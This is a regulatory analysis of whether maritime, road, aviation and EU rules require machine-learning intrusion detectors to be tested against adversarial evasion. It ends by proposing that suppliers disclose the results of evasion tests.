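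An intrusion detector is optional. If a ship has one, the supplier of the monitored system must qualify the detector for use, and the classification society must verify it through documents and tests on board. The only detector test that E26 spells out checks that the detector is passive, meaning it can't activate protections that might disrupt the ship's equipment. This requirement also removes the feedback that attacks such as NetMasquerade need.

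E26's rules for remote maintenance require a software update to be tested before it is installed, and the supplier must confirm the result. These rules would probably apply if a company sent a retrained detector to its ships over a satellite link. A classification society could then ask for a new evasion test with each update, although E26 does not require it to.

IACS's *UR E27* (2022) supports detection mainly by requiring onboard systems to record security events. A detector can analyze those records, but they don't make the detector harder to evade.

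### International guidelines and European law

In 2017 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a resolution asking governments to make sure that shipping companies addressed cyber risk in their safety management from 2021. The accompanying guidelines are recommendations. ABB's *Rules for engagement on ship cyber security* lists detection among the functions in the framework, but the guidelines cover company procedures and set no performance test for a detector.

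NIS2, a 2022 EU directive, is binding through national law. It covers port authorities, companies that operate equipment in ports, and shipping companies, but not the shipping companies' individual ships. Article 21 requires these organizations to manage incidents, which the directive defines to include detecting them, and to have procedures for assessing whether their security measures work. An operator could reasonably include evasion tests in those procedures. NIS2's preamble encourages the use of AI to detect attacks, but the directive has no matching provision on attacks against that AI.

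Rules for road vehicles come closer to requiring tests against evasion. UN Regulation 155, which the EU applies to new vehicles, requires manufacturers to take measures to detect cyberattacks. Before a vehicle type is approved, they must also do sufficient testing to show that their security measures are effective. The regulation's list of threats includes malicious messages on internal networks such as the CAN bus. It does not specify that tests of a learned detector must include attacks altered to evade it, though a strict approval authority could decide that testing without them is insufficient. In aviation, EU information-security rules that have applied in full since February 2026 require organisations to detect incidents that could affect flight safety, but they do not require a test for evasion either.

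### Would the EU AI Act cover these detectors?

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to change their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data and adversarial examples. The article doesn't set a minimum score or prescribe adversarial training, so a developer could choose another defence.

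The duty applies only to high-risk systems. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways, one of which is to have a use listed in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. The annex's entry on critical infrastructure covers safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not in ports, shipping, railways or aviation.

Recital 55, part of the Act's preamble, states that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components, which suggests that an intrusion detector on a road-traffic control network would not qualify. Recitals aren't binding, though courts use them to interpret the law, and the word "solely" leaves room for argument. Software that monitors a road tunnel's ventilation controls for both intruders and dangerous faults could count as a safety component, while a pure intrusion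 detector on the same network would not. An attacker might fool both programs with the same forged readings, but only the first program's developer would have a duty under Article 15.

The other way for an AI system to qualify as high-risk is to be a safety component of a product that has its own EU safety laws and needs an outside safety assessment. However, Article 15 doesn't apply directly to marine equipment, motor vehicles, railways and civil aviation, which the Act lists separately in Section B of Annex I. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new technical rules under the laws for those sectors.

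Port cranes are machinery, which SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* identifies as a special case under the 2026 amendments to the Act. The developer of a crane's monitoring system would therefore have to check those provisions as well.

| Detector | Does Article 15 apply directly? |
|---|---|
| Watches a port's or shipping company's network | Probably not, because Annex III doesn't list ports or shipping |
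| Watches a road-traffic control network for intruders only | Probably not, because of recital 55 |
| Also performs a safety function in road traffic | Possibly, from 2 December 2027 |
| Built into marine equipment, a car, a train or an aircraft | No, but future sector rules must take it into account |
| Built into a port crane | Depends on its function and the rules for machinery |

No developer has to comply with Article 15 yet. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. It moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out. The delay was partly meant to have technical standards ready first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus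 for AI approved*. Cooley adds that the amendments clarified the Act's scope, so it is worth checking any classification against the amended text.

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, may matter more to companies that sell intrusion detectors. It lists intrusion detection systems as important products, in a class whose makers can't rely on their own assessment alone. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must test their products' security regularly and may not sell them with known exploitable vulnerabilities, which the law defines as weaknesses an attacker could use under practical conditions. An adversarial example that works on a real terminal's network could meet that definition, but a laboratory result that relies on traffic that couldn't occur on a real network probably would not. The law doesn't mention adversarial examples, and it exempts certified marine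 equipment and many products for vehicles and aviation.

### Voluntary guidance on evasion

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST AI 100-2, updated in March 2025) covers evasion, but following it is voluntary. It classifies evasion attacks by what the attacker knows and discusses the limits of three possible defences: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification (mathematical proof of how a model behaves). It gives buyers and developers a shared vocabulary for describing a test but doesn't set a pass mark.

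MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI, also includes evasion. Testers could use it to include learned detectors in the penetration tests that the Coast Guard rule already requires. The British government's 2025 code of practice for AI security, also voluntary, asks developers to test models for security before release. An operator can make any of this guidance binding on a supplier by writing it into a purchase contract, which is currently the most direct way to require an evasion test.

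### Specific tests or general risk management?

One argument for a specific duty is that a detector can pass every check that E26 lists and score well on unaltered attacks, yet miss most altered ones. Few port or shipping companies have the expertise to discover this themselves, and a supplier has little reason to publish a poor result. Regulators also can't rely on incidents to reveal the problem, because successful evasions are hard to confirm.

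Supporters of general risk management can point out that operators have more urgent weaknesses than evasion. For example, the AI products that detected nothing in the Coast Guard's 2025 missions needed correct configuration more than adversarial training. A general duty to manage risk lets an operator fix such problems first, and it doesn't need rewriting whenever attack methods change.

A badly designed test could also do harm. If the law named one attack method, developers could pass by training against that method, while other methods still evaded the detector, as happened in the car tests. E26 makes intrusion detectors optional, so an expensive test might persuade some shipowners not to install one.

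The cost would depend heavily on the type of detector. Suppose a thorough evasion test costs $50,000. A supplier that sells the same trained classifier to 200 ships could spread that cost across them, which comes to $250 per ship. But an anomaly detector that learns from each ship's own traffic might need a separate $50,000 test on every ship, and further tests after updates.

A narrow duty on suppliers therefore seems more practical than a general duty on ships. Anyone selling a learned detector for a safety-critical transport network would have to disclose how it performed against attackers who knew the defence, and which changes those attackers could make. Classification societies could request these results when verifying a detector under E26, and ports could request them when buying one. For anomaly detectors, the supplier could test a few representative installations and check the others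 with a smaller set of altered attacks. Regulators could wait to set a minimum score until there are agreed tests on real maritime traffic, because a minimum chosen now would rest mostly on data from cars and office networks.
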